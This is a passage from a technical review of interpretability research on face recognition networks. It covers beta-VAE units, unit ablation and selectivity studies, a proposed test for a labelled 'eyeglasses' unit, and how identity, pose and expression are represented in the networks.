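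$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\,KL\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second is a charge for the information that the numbers carry, and $\beta$ sets its size. In the usual form of the model, the encoder gives every unit $i$ a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$, and the charge before multiplying by $\beta$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\right)$$

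A unit that doesn't vary with the photograph has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and its penalty is 0. A unit with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.1 has a penalty of about 2.3. With a large enough $\beta$, training tends to leave some units unused and make each of the others encode a separate factor, such as age or smiling. Because each unit has its own spread, rotating the units usually gives a distribution that the encoder can't produce. This objective therefore distinguishes between axes, unlike a recognition loss.

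Higgins and colleagues compared these units with existing recordings of 159 neurons in a face-selective area of the macaque brain, made while two animals viewed 2,100 faces. They predicted each neuron's firing rate from all of a model's units, and gave the model a high alignment score if the prediction for a neuron depended mainly on one unit. The beta-VAEs scored higher than every other model, including VGG-Face, a network trained to tell 2,622 people apart. Across 400 beta-VAEs, the networks that separated factors better, according to an independent measure, also had units that matched neurons better (a correlation of 0.96).

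When the researchers replaced the neurons with random mixtures of neurons, alignment dropped almost to the level of a random baseline. Bau and colleagues ran a similar test with rotations, but these mixtures were not rotations. All their weights were positive, so the weight vectors of two mixtures would typically have a cosine of about 0.64, compared with 0 for two axes of a rotation. The mixtures therefore resembled one another, which may explain part of the drop.

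The units were also only moderately easy to name. For one beta-VAE with 11 active units, 300 people chose from 17 descriptions of how the picture changed when one unit's value changed. On average, 32% chose a unit's most popular description, compared with 12% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 11% to 71%, partly because people split their votes between similar descriptions such as eye size and eye distance.

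These results show that the training objective can determine whether unit axes are meaningful, but comparisons within the study suggest that recognition training doesn't have the same effect. A model with the same encoder as the beta-VAE, trained to classify the same 2,100 faces by identity, aligned much less closely with monkey neurons than the beta-VAE did. That model was a limited stand-in for a recognition network, because it was trained on only one photograph of each person plus slightly shifted copies. Low alignment with monkey neurons also doesn't rule out that people could name a unit.

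*Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing* more clearly distinguishes a model's axes from the information it holds. Its authors trained a related model with 24 units on CelebA and agreed on names for 16 of them, such as "smile" and "skin tone". They judged the other eight to be mixed. A standard model without the extra pressure to separate factors had units that each changed several things at once. Yet the two models' representations correlated at 0.92 under a method that ignores linear mixing of the units, so both held much the same information, though only the first had it along axes that people could name.

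### Training a recognition network for interpretable units

Yin, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Interpretable Face Recognition*, tied the template coordinates of a recognition network to parts of the face. Each coordinate is the average of its own 24 by 24 map, so a researcher can see where it responds. They added two losses to the usual identity loss.

The first penalises overlap between the maps of different units. On its own, this doesn't favour any particular axes. Maps with values (1, 0) and (0, 1) don't overlap, so their dot product is zero, but their mixtures (1, 1) and (1, −1) also have a dot product of zero. An earlier step makes the unit axes special by keeping only the 24 strongest of the 576 values in each map and setting the rest to zero. A mixture of an eye map and a mouth map would lose about half of its strong values.

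For the second loss, Yin and colleagues covered a patch of each face and trained the network to keep 260 of the template's 320 numbers nearly unchanged, so only a small set of units can respond to any one part of the face. Recognition became clearly worse when they required all 320 to stay the same.

Before the change, the units' average peaks clustered near the middle of the face. Afterwards, their average distance from the centre of all the peaks rose from 6.9 to 18.7 pixels, in images 96 pixels wide. Recognition improved for a small network, whose FNMR on IJB-C at an FMR of 1% fell from 12.9% to 10.8%, and barely changed for a ResNet-50, whose FNMR went from 4.1% to 4.2%. We would expect this from the rotation argument, since a designer can choose a template's axes without giving up accuracy.

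The new losses account for only part of the small network's improvement. On an earlier benchmark, IJB-A, its FNMR fell from 25.7% to 21.1% when Yin and colleagues added the partly covered faces to its training data, and to 20.7% with the new losses. They measured the spread of the peaks only on the small network, so the ResNet-50 result shows that accuracy held up with the extra losses but not how far its units separated.

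Each unit in this network is tied to a place on the face rather than to a facial attribute. A "nose" unit might respond to the width of the nose, its shading or a feature that has no name. These places do carry information about identity. Yin and colleagues searched 300 photographs of 150 people for the other photograph of the same person, using only the units for one part of the face. The correct photograph ranked first 71% of the time for the eyes, 69% for the nose and 58% for the mouth.

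### Mixed units in transformers

In a vision transformer, each patch has a vector that passes from layer to layer. Each layer takes weighted sums of this vector as input and adds its output back to it. No ReLU acts on the vector directly, so the rotation argument applies to it almost as well as to a template. Layer normalisation is a partial exception, because it averages over the coordinates and rescales each one separately.

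Studies of general image models fit this account. In the 2025 conference paper *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on these vectors at every layer of three transformers. They and 16 people from outside the field then rated a mix of sparse features and raw units from one of the models, without knowing which was which. Both groups found the sparse features easier to interpret at every layer.

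The researchers also kept only the components that mattered most for a decision and replaced the rest with their median values. For a transformer trained to classify images, the retained sparse features preserved 94% of its behaviour on average, compared with 61% for raw units and 25% for randomly chosen units. This comparison favours sparse features because a sparse autoencoder is trained to describe each vector with few active features. The blind ratings are therefore better evidence that the units are mixed.

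Kim, Kim and colleagues describe transformer units as more mixed than convolutional ones, but they take this from earlier work and didn't test a convolutional network themselves. However, in the comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues, the best single-concept labels fitted transformer units somewhat better than units in ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

Each transformer layer also contains a small fully connected network that applies a nonlinear step to each hidden unit separately. In a face recognition transformer, these units would be more promising to label than the coordinates of the patch vectors or the template.

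## Whether labelled units affect recognition

A correctly labelled unit may have no effect on whether the network matches two photographs. Later layers may give its response little weight, or other units may carry the same information. Researchers can find out whether the unit matters only by changing it and measuring recognition. *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* (2022) reports such an experiment on groups of units, but these were selective for particular people and had no facial labels.

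### Units selective for particular people

*Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* tested a VGG-16 face network on ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities. The paper called a unit identity-selective if an analysis of variance showed that its responses differed between people at the 1% significance level. This test is lenient, because a unit passes when identity explains about 15% of the variation in its responses, and a unit with random responses would average about 10%.

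Every layer contained selective units, and their share was high in both the early and the late layers. The researchers suggest that simple properties such as contrast, wrinkles or colourful makeup were enough to tell faces apart in the early layers. They also mention that later layers had fewer units. VGG-16 has more channels in its deeper layers, so they must have counted each position in a feature map as a separate unit. Some of the non-selective units may therefore be positions that cover mostly background.

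The researchers then looked for selective units whose average response to at least one person was more than two standard deviations above the average for all 50 people. They called a unit "single-identity" if one person passed this cut-off and "multiple-identity" if several did. If a unit's average responses to the 50 people follow a bell curve, about one person will pass by chance (50 × 0.023 = 1.1), so a single-identity unit need not be a detector for that person. Of the multiple-identity units in two late layers, 24.9% and 36.5% responded strongly to people whose faces lay close together on a map of the layer's responses. These units may respond to something those people share, which a facial label could describe.

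To test whether the selectivity carried over to new faces, the researchers trained a classifier to name the person from one group of units at a time. The classifier could identify 50 other celebrities from selective units but not from non-selective units, even when both groups had the same number of units. The same difference appeared with cartoon versions, two-tone images, caricatures and upside-down faces, although accuracy was lower. The selection therefore did not merely fit the original 500 photographs. But these decoding results don't show that the network relies on the selective units.

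### Removing the selective units

The researchers next set units to zero, without retraining the network, and measured identification again:

| Units set to zero | Effect on identification |
|---|---|
| 10% at random in every convolutional layer | small drop, mainly in later layers |
| 30 to 50% at random in every convolutional layer | clear drop in later layers |
| 70 to 90% at random in every convolutional layer | identification fails |
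| All single-identity units | similar to removing 10% at random |
| All multiple-identity units | close to the intact network |
| All single- and multiple-identity units | similar to removing 30% at random |
| 30% at random in one layer | little effect on later layers, unless it is the first layer |

The researchers conclude that identity-selective units are critical for telling faces apart. Whether the table supports this depends on how many units they removed. If the single- and multiple-identity units make up 10% of the network, they matter much more than average, because removing them does as much damage as removing 30% of units at random. If they make up 30%, they matter no more than average. The researchers don't report what happens when they remove the same number of units at random, or when they remove only non-selective units.

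The measure of damage also differs from how face recognition works in practice. The classifier appears to have learned from the damaged network's responses, so it could adapt to them. A recognition system compares templates using a fixed formula and threshold, so it cannot adapt. The experiment therefore shows how much identity information survives the damage, but the false non-match rate (FNMR) could rise even if all of it survived.

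### Comparison with recorded neurons

The same study compared the network with neurons in one macaque and eight human patients, who all saw the same 500 faces. In the monkey, the researchers used 53 recording channels in the inferotemporal cortex, a visual area. In the patients, they recorded 667 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus, of which 76 (11.4%) were identity-selective. The network's late layers had a higher share of single-identity units than the human sample did.

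The researchers calculated how differently the neurons responded to each pair of celebrities, did the same for each layer of the network, and correlated the two sets of differences. The monkey recordings matched the middle and later layers, and the human recordings matched the last layers best. The human match was statistically significant but may be very weak. An earlier preprint based on 490 human neurons, *Face identity selectivity in the deep neural network and human brain* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2021), plots correlations no higher than about 0.06, which would mean that the two sets of differences share less than 1% of their variation. Even a strong match would not show that any particular unit affects recognition, because the method compares whole populations.

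### Selectivity and importance in image classifiers

Researchers have tested single units more thoroughly in networks that classify images. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the most selective units are also the most important. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

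where $\mu_{max}$ is its average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average for all the others. A unit with averages of 6 and 2 scores 0.5. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's loss rose.

A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much damage removing it did. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095. In one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Morcos and colleagues warn that studying highly selective units may be misleading, but note that they tested selectivity for classes, not features.

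*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports that removing a single unit can sharply reduce accuracy on particular classes. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Those two drops together lower the average over 365 classes by only 0.1 points. More than half of the units in the same layer caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when removed.

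Picking out the worst-affected of 365 classes after each unit is removed will always turn up some large drops in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions from a rotated copy of the layer. This caused smaller drops in the worst-affected class than removing units did, so the choice of the worst class does not fully explain the effect.

They also tested whether a unit's match with named concepts predicts what its removal will damage. They trained a simple classifier to predict the class most damaged by removing a unit from the unit's IoU with each concept in the Network Dissection dictionary. On two networks not used in training, it was right for 38.7% of units. This is good evidence that labels can be informative about a unit's role, at least in a scene classifier.

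The two studies are mostly compatible, because an average over many classes can hide severe damage to a few. This explains less of the results for digits and CIFAR-10, because each has only ten classes. A 23-point drop in one of ten classes would lower the average by 2.3 points, which is easier to notice. Units also differ in how specialised they are. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

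A face recognition network compares people who were not in its training data, so it has no fixed classes to check one by one. Researchers can instead divide the test pairs by what differs between the two photographs, such as glasses, a beard or a smile. Single units may also have smaller effects than in AlexNet, because face recognition ResNets use batch normalisation, which Zhou and colleagues found leaves less class information in each unit.

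### Networks trained without selective units

A removal experiment tests a network that learned with the unit in place, so it cannot show whether the network needed to develop such a unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by adding average class selectivity to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\overline{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the units. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of small images, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. Penalising selectivity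 in the units made even the most selective directions in the layer less selective, so the selectivity had not simply moved to other directions.

Selective units are therefore largely unnecessary for these tasks, but a network that has them may still use them. The bed unit mattered in its network, even if another network could recognise bedrooms without one.

### How removing a unit can mislead

Redundancy can hide a unit's role. Suppose two units each output 1 when a face has glasses and 0 otherwise, and a later unit switches on if their sum exceeds 0.5. If one of the two is removed, the sum for a face with glasses is still 1, so the later unit stays on. If both are removed, it stays off. Testing the units one at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that neither mattered. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy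 for a given class. Removing five units lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units had almost no effect.

Setting a unit to zero can also exaggerate its role. If a unit's values always lie between 4 and 6, zero gives the later layers an input they never received in training, which may itself cause the damage. This is not a problem for a unit that is zero on most photographs. Replacing a unit's value with its average is not always safer, and Morcos and colleagues found that it did more damage than zero in their CIFAR-10 networks. One possible reason is that the average can be a value the unit never takes. For example, a unit with a value of 0 for 90% of images and 10 for the rest has an average of 1. Using the unit's value from a comparable photograph avoids both problems.

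Later layers can also compensate without retraining. If one unit normally suppresses another, removing the first lets the second respond, and the second may partly replace it. Compensation or redundancy could explain why removing 30% of one layer in the VGG-16 face network had so little effect on later layers. The researchers call this "plasticity", but the network's weights did not change. Recording the later layers before and after a removal would help distinguish the two explanations.

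Damage alone doesn't show that a unit's label explains its role either. Zhou and colleagues found that ablating units with larger weights did more damage, both overall and to the class most affected. Ablating a unit labelled "eyeglasses" could therefore raise the FNMR only because the unit has large weights. A fair test needs comparison units that are similar in every respect except the label.

### A test for one labelled unit

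Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, show how to turn a vague claim about selective units into one that an experiment could refute. The claim that such units are "the foundation" of a network is too vague to test. The claim that they exist is testable, but finding them says little about what they do. The strongest version in their example predicts that removing a unit will reduce accuracy on images containing its feature, in proportion to its selectivity. It also sets out a rival prediction, that removing a direction spread over many units will do more damage. (A unit's own axis is one possible direction, so the best direction can never do less damage than the best unit. A fair comparison would remove equal amounts of activity.)

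For a face recognition network and an "eyeglasses" unit in a convolutional layer, a sound test could go as follows:

1. Collect pairs of photographs of the same person without glasses, and edit glasses onto one photograph in each pair. In a second copy of the pairs, add a hairband instead. Editing keeps the person's sex and age the same, which avoids the problem of confounded labels.
2. Check that the unit responds to the glasses and not to the hairband.
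3. In each edited photograph, restore the unit's map to what it was before the edit, leave the rest of the layer alone, and let the later layers compute the template.
4. Measure the FNMR for both sets of pairs, with the threshold fixed beforehand at a low false match rate (FMR). Then measure the FMR again on different people, including pairs in which both wear glasses.
5. Repeat the measurements with randomly chosen units from the same layer that have similar activations and weights, changing each by the same amount as the "eyeglasses" unit.

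The FMR matters because the change could raise or lower cosines in general. If the FNMR rises while the FMR falls, the system may only have become stricter. The researcher should then reset the threshold to restore the original FMR and count the errors again.

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how many of 1,000 same-person pairs the system wrongly rejects:

| Change inside the network | Glasses added to one photograph | Hairband added to one photograph |
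|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 60 |
| "Eyeglasses" unit restored | 120 | 61 |
| Average of 100 comparison units | 83 | 62 |
| Comparison unit with the most errors on glasses pairs | 92 | 63 |

Restoring the unit raises the FNMR from 8% to 12% on pairs that differ in glasses, but barely changes it on pairs that differ in a hairband. None of the 100 comparison units produces nearly as large an increase. The unit therefore affects recognition in a way that fits its label. Because errors rise when the unit no longer responds to the glasses, its response must have helped the later layers compensate for them.

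The effect would be easy to miss on an ordinary benchmark. If 10% of same-person pairs differed in glasses and the other pairs were unaffected, the overall FNMR would rise by 0.4 points.

If wrong rejections on the glasses pairs instead fell from 80 to 50, the unit would still affect recognition, but its response would have been making the two templates of the same person less similar. If they rose only to 83, as for a typical comparison unit, the unit might play no part, or other units might be doing the same job. The next step would then be to change all the "eyeglasses" units together and compare the effect with that of changing random groups of the same size.

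### What face studies have tested

Published face studies cover parts of this test. Rot and colleagues edited glasses and other items out of photographs, but they did not change the sparse features. Todorov and colleagues moved templates along sparse features and measured the FNMR, but not on pairs chosen to differ in the named concept. The VGG-16 study removed whole groups of identity-selective units and compared the damage with random removals, but it had no facial labels and did not measure the FNMR.

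None of these three studies changed a unit with a facial label and then measured the FNMR on pairs that differ in the labelled concept. Rot and colleagues edited photographs that could be a starting point, but they used only 16 pairs for glasses, so a single extra rejection would raise the FNMR by about 6 percentage points.

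## What unit labels say about identity, pose and expression

Dissection can label units only with concepts from its dictionary. The Face Dictionary of Teotia and colleagues has 16 facial attributes, 12 action units and nine parts of the face, plus subgroups of age, gender, ethnicity and skin tone. It has no labels for individual people, head angles or emotions. If a histogram shows no units for one of these, that may reflect the dictionary rather than the network, so other methods are needed to determine what the network represents.

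### How many people attributes could separate

Describing each person's template as a list of the dictionary's concepts would allow at most about 4.2 million different descriptions. Each yes-or-no attribute at most doubles the number of groups into which faces can be divided, so $k$ attributes give at most $2^k$ groups, and the dictionary's 16 attributes give at most 65,536. Its global concepts (two genders, four age groups, four ethnicities and two skin tones) multiply this by 64. If the world's eight billion people were spread evenly across these combinations, about 1,900 people would share each one.

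Half of the 16 attributes can also change between two photographs of the same person: glasses, lipstick, rosy cheeks, an open mouth and the four concepts for facial hair. The other eight, with the global concepts, allow 16,384 combinations. A system that accepted any two faces with the same combination would have a false match rate (FMR) of at least one in 16,384. Border-control tests use an FMR of one in a million, which is about 60 times lower.

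Even this figure assumes that half of people have each attribute. If a share $p$ of people have an attribute, two strangers agree on it with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 0.50 when half of people have it and 0.82 when a tenth do. Two strangers would agree on eight independent attributes 0.4% of the time if half of people had each one, but 20% of the time if a tenth did.

Correlation between attributes makes matters worse, because some combinations hardly ever occur. In the earlier example of 500 women and 500 men, 396 of the women and four of the men wore lipstick. Two random people from this group have the same sex 50% of the time. They match on both sex and lipstick 41% of the time, compared with 26% if lipstick were independent of sex, because nearly everyone is either a woman with lipstick or a man without. Some combinations are impossible by definition, such as "No Beard" with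 "Goatee".

So the dictionary has no labels for much of what distinguishes one person from another. A direct test would use pairs of different people who share every label in the dictionary. If a network still judged nearly all of these pairs to be different people, it would have to be using properties that have no label in the dictionary.

*Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* reports that some units in a VGG-16 network respond to particular people. Rot and colleagues rejected sparse features that only one person's photographs activated. The Face Dictionary could at best label such a unit with one of the person's attributes. Adding people's names to the dictionary would help only with units that respond to those people.

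### How attributes arrange the templates

Attributes still affect how a network arranges people. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) studied the templates of five convolutional networks, using about 30 photographs of each of 1,965 people in CelebA. For each of CelebA's 40 attributes, the paper compared the distances between people who share a label to the distances between people whose labels differ. It used at most one photograph per person for each label, so that photographs of the same person would not dominate the result.

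They measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, suppose 60% of pairs with the same label are closer than some distance, compared with 45% of pairs with different labels. If that is the largest gap at any distance, the statistic is 0.15. It is 0 if the label makes no difference to distance and 1 if the two sets of distances don't overlap.

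They also measured how much each attribute varies between photographs of one person, using entropy. If someone smiles in a share $p$ of their photographs, the entropy is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of "smiling" across a person's photographs is 1 bit if they smile in half of them and 0 if they smile in all or none. Averaged over people, entropy was low for "male" and "bald" and high for "smiling" and "mouth slightly open".

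The attributes that varied least within a person made the most difference to the distances between people. The rank correlation between the two measures was between −0.57 and −0.66, depending on the network. Training should have this effect because the loss pulls together all the photographs of one person, which limits how far a property that often changes between those photographs can move the template.

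The correlation is hard to interpret for rare attributes. An attribute that appears at random in 2% of photographs has an entropy of at most 0.14 bits, even though it carries no information about identity. Low entropy can therefore mean that an attribute is rare rather than fixed for each person. Comparing an attribute's entropy within people with its entropy over all photographs would distinguish these cases. The 40 attributes are also not independent, since beards, lipstick and makeup all correlate with sex.

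No attribute had a statistic close to 1, so none divides the templates into separate clusters as identity does. Sex and baldness partly indicate where in the space a person's templates lie, but not what distinguishes that person from people with nearby templates.

One of the five networks has the same architecture and training dataset as the FaceNet that Teotia and colleagues dissected. Its distances depended more on attributes than an ArcFace network's did. It was also the least accurate of the five on LFW, with 98.5% against at least 99.5% for the others. Newer recognition networks may therefore not have as many labelled units as FaceNet did. This evidence is indirect, because Leroy and colleagues examined templates rather than late convolutional channels.

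### Pose is missing from the dictionary

The Face Dictionary has no concept for which way a head is turned, but it contains "Left Cheek" and "Right Cheek". Turning the head makes one cheek larger in the picture and hides the other, so a unit that responds to turned heads could get a cheek label.

Some networks contain units tuned to pose. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (2023) reports units that respond alike to a face turned left and the same face turned equally far right. They appeared in the fully connected layers of networks trained to recognise objects, even when the training pictures contained no faces. The paper proposes that because many objects are symmetrical, a network learning to tell them apart develops intermediate responses that mirror one another when the picture is mirrored, and that later units pool these responses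 over a large area.

### Measuring how much a layer holds

Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, estimated how much different layers reveal about identity, age, sex and yaw, the angle by which a head is turned to one side. They called their measure expressivity. It is an estimate of mutual information, the amount that one quantity tells us about another. For a layer's values $F$ and a property $A$, they trained a small auxiliary network $T$ to maximise

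$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\,[T(F,A)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\,[e^{T(F,A)}]$$

The auxiliary network takes the layer's values for a photograph and a label, such as a yaw angle, and outputs a score. The angle belongs to the same photograph in real pairs and to a randomly chosen one in shuffled pairs. If the layer's values contain no information about yaw, no scoring rule can distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones, and the best result is 0. If there were four equally common angles and the angle could always be determined from the values, the best result would be ln 4, or about 1.39.

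They applied this to two recognition networks, a ResNet-101 and an Inception-ResNet-v2, using photographs and video frames from IJB-C. Another network estimated the age, sex and yaw of each face. They also predicted yaw by linear regression, training on 3,000 images and testing on 2,000. These are the results for yaw in the ResNet:

| Layer | Channels or coordinates used | Yaw error, in degrees | Yaw expressivity |
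|---|---|---|---|
| Middle convolutional layer | 11 of 1,024 | 11.42 | 1.36 |
| Late convolutional layer | 42 of 2,048 | 8.64 | 1.48 |
| Last pooling layer | all 2,048 | 11.57 | 1.23 |
| Template | all 512 | 11.65 | 0.59 |

In both networks, the early and middle layers had high expressivity for yaw, sex and age but low expressivity for identity. Identity expressivity rose sharply between the last pooling layer and the template, and expressivity for yaw and sex was lowest in the template. Of the three properties that training does not reward directly, age had the highest expressivity in the template, followed by sex and then yaw.

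The order developed during training. In the final layer, expressivity for sex, age and yaw peaked within the first 25,000 training steps in the ResNet and the first 40,000 in the other network. Yaw expressivity then fell quickly in the ResNet, from 1.13 at 25,000 steps to 0.68 at 100,000 and 0.59 at 200,000. Sex and age expressivity fell much less. Age expressivity was 1.22 at 50,000 steps and 1.19 at 200,000.

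### What the expressivity figures can support

Dhar and colleagues take the order as a sign of how much each property matters for recognition, with age the most important, but the measure doesn't support that conclusion. Sex is nearly binary, and a binary property's mutual information with anything is at most ln 2, or 0.69, so age could easily score higher. Dhar and colleagues make this point in more general terms. They add that most people in IJB-C were photographed over a short period, so age partly indicates who the person is, and that the age estimates came from the appearance of the face. In any case, a property that is easy to decode may not affect whether two faces match.

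Expressivity seems to measure how easily a small network can extract a property from a layer. It can't be the amount of information in the layer, because the template is computed from the pooling layer and so cannot hold more information about identity, yet its identity expressivity is much higher. The drop in yaw expressivity from 1.23 to 0.59 may therefore mean that pose became harder to extract, without the network losing most of the information about it.

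The regression errors barely change between the pooling layer and the template, which seems to support this, but the comparison is biased against the pooling layer. A regression with 2,048 inputs and only 3,000 training images fits a lot of noise. In an ordinary regression, this would make the error on new images about 1.8 times as large as it would be with unlimited training data, compared with 1.1 times for the template's 512 inputs. Yaw is probably considerably easier to predict from the pooling layer than the table suggests.

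The first row is the most relevant to unit labels. The 11 channels, which Dhar and colleagues chose at random, predicted yaw about as well as the whole template. Pose information must therefore be common among the channels of that layer, which is not surprising because their maps record where the eyes and nose are. This doesn't mean that each channel is a pose detector, since the regression could use all 2,156 values in the maps. Still, dissecting the same layer with the Face Dictionary would produce no pose labels.

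### A direction for turning the head

Leroy and colleagues found signs that pose has a fairly consistent direction in the template space. They used an image generator to make many pictures of each of 40 artificial people, changing one property at a time, such as head angle, age, expression or lighting. For each picture, they computed the direction $v$ in which a small change moved the template, scaled to length 1. They then averaged

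$$1 - v \cdot v'$$

over nearby pictures of the same person. The result is 0 if the change always moves the template in the same direction and 1 if the directions are, on average, at right angles. They call it invariance energy, on the theory that a network that has learned to ignore a property will move the template in disorderly directions when the property changes.

Head angle and age had the lowest energy of the eight properties Leroy and colleagues tested, in all three networks. Turning the head therefore moves a person's template in a more consistent direction than changing the expression does. When they retrained two networks on pictures that varied in only one property, the energy for that property rose more than when they retrained on any other, which supports their reading of the measure. However, the measure ignores how far the template moves, so a low value doesn't show that pose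 has a large effect on matching.

Researchers could easily add pose to the Face Dictionary. Stage I of the hierarchical procedure needs no masks, so it could treat frontal, half-turned and profile views as three more global subgroups. The photographs would need to show the same people in all three views, or differences between people could be mistaken for differences in pose.

### Action units are not expressions

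Expression is the only one of the three properties that the dictionary partly covers. Its 12 action units include the inner brow raiser, the cheek raiser, the lip corner puller and the jaw drop. The dictionary also includes "Mouth Slightly Open", but it has no concept for smiling, fear or surprise.

An expression usually combines several action units. Surprise, for example, typically involves raised brows and a dropped jaw. A network unit that responded only when both occurred together would be a good surprise detector, but Stage II assigns each unit to one region of the face, so it would name this unit after either a brow movement or the jaw drop and omit the other.

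An action unit is also a movement, while the dictionary contains still photographs, each taken from one angle. A person whose lip corners naturally turn up can look as if they are pulling them up. From the side, one corner of the mouth is hidden and the other has a different outline. If most of the dictionary's photographs are close to frontal, a network unit that detects smiles from any angle would get the same label as one that detects them only from the front.

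Training a network to recognise expressions can produce units that resemble facial action units. Khorrami et al. (2015), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Facial Action Units When Doing Expression Recognition?*, visualised the patterns that most strongly activated the units of such a network and compared them with action-unit labels. Face recognition networks are not trained to distinguish expressions, and among the networks that Teotia and colleagues dissected, action-unit labels were prominent only in the one that rated beauty. This result might suggest that recognition networks discard expression.

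### Expression in the template

Face recognition networks retain information about expression. Colón, Castillo and O'Toole (2021), in *Facial expression is retained in deep networks trained for face identification*, used 4,060 photographs of 58 actors. In each of two sessions, every actor posed seven expressions, including a neutral one, and was photographed from five angles ranging from one full profile to the other. A ResNet-101 trained only to identify people turned each photograph into a template.

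Linear classifiers then predicted the expression from the template. Each classifier was trained on photographs from one camera angle and tested on photographs of an actor it had not seen, taken from the other angles. The classifiers correctly identified 76.8% of happy faces. Surprise, disgust, anger, neutral and sadness followed in that order, then fear at 42.0%. Random guessing would be right about 14.3% of the time.

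Accuracy was about the same at every angle. The template therefore holds information about expression that carries over from a frontal view to a profile, even though the pixels that show a smile are very different. A mask drawn on one photograph cannot show that the information carries over. The result also compares well with that of a network trained on expression itself, which in *Challenging the Classical View* recognised expressions correctly 53.4% of the time on photographs from the same collection, taken from an angle held out of the final training step. The tests are too different to rank the two networks, but a network trained for identity clearly keeps a lot of information about expression.

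Colón and colleagues also compared each actor's templates with one another. Full profiles differed clearly from frontal and half-turned views of the same person, while changes of expression made less difference. Photographs still grouped by actor, and the researchers conclude that keeping information about expression and viewpoint in the template has no computational consequences. That conclusion is too strong, because groups of photographs can look well separated with only 58 people, and a system with a strict threshold could still fail to match a frightened face in profile to a neutral frontal view of the same person. Measuring the false non-match rate separately for pairs that differ in expression would show whether expression affects recognition.

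### Expression-selective units in VGG-Face

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Emerged human-like facial expression representation in a deep convolutional neural network*, looked for single units selective for expression. They gave VGG-Face, a face recognition network, photographs of 104 people with six expressions each. In the last convolutional layer, they counted each position in each feature map as a separate unit, for a total of 100,352 units (14 × 14 × 512). They called a unit expression-selective if its response differed significantly between expressions but not between people, at the 1% level.

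The search found 1,259 units that responded to expression but not to identity, or 1.25% of the layer. If no units responded to expression, a test at the 1% level would still pass about 1,000 by chance. Excluding units that respond to identity lowers that number, so chance explains most of the 1,259 only if few units in the layer responded to identity. The count alone is weak evidence either way. The same search found 835 units in a network of nearly the same design trained on objects, and 644 in an untrained one.

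The joint responses of all the selective units provide better evidence. The researchers trained a classifier on these responses to the original photographs, then tested it on new photographs. The table shows the percentage it classified correctly; guessing would give 16.7%.

| Photographs | Trained on faces | Trained on objects | Untrained | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those used to find the units | 76.8 | | | |
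| New posed photographs of 67 people | 67.9 | | | 73.5 |
| 4,800 everyday photographs | 29.6 | 23.3 | 21.6 | 46.8 |

The result in the first row is probably too high, because the researchers chose the units using the same photographs they tested them on. The 67.9% doesn't have this problem, and noise could not produce it, so at least some of the units must carry information about expression. On everyday photographs, though, most of the ability to distinguish expressions disappears, and the advantage over an untrained network is only 8 percentage points.

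Zhou and colleagues also argue that face training makes the units' perception of expression resemble people's. The face-trained network's mistakes correlated with people's (0.48 on the posed photographs and 0.27 on the everyday ones), while the other two networks' mistakes did not on the everyday photographs. When the researchers blended one expression gradually into another, the face-trained network's answers switched fairly abruptly near the middle, as people's do, while the other networks' answers changed more evenly. The face-trained network's greater accuracy might explain some of this difference. If noise makes different faces switch at widely different points, the average over many faces will change gradually even if each face switches abruptly.

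The labelled units were not compared with units that are not selective. If 1,259 randomly chosen positions from the same layer predicted expression equally well, the selected ones would not be distinctive. This is a real possibility, because 11 random channels predicted yaw. The search also excluded any unit that responded to both identity and expression. The population view predicts such mixed units, so the search could not test that view.

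The selective units are also single positions rather than whole channels. There are 1,259 of them across 512 channels, an average of about 2.5 of the 196 positions in each channel, which is far too few to label a whole channel with an expression. These results therefore do not identify emotion detectors, which the Face Dictionary has no names for.

The table below compares the evidence for identity, pose and expression. In the last column, evidence that changing a unit alters the match counts as stronger than evidence that changing the photograph alters the template.

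| Property | Nameable with the Face Dictionary | Decodable from the template | Found in single units | Shown to affect matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
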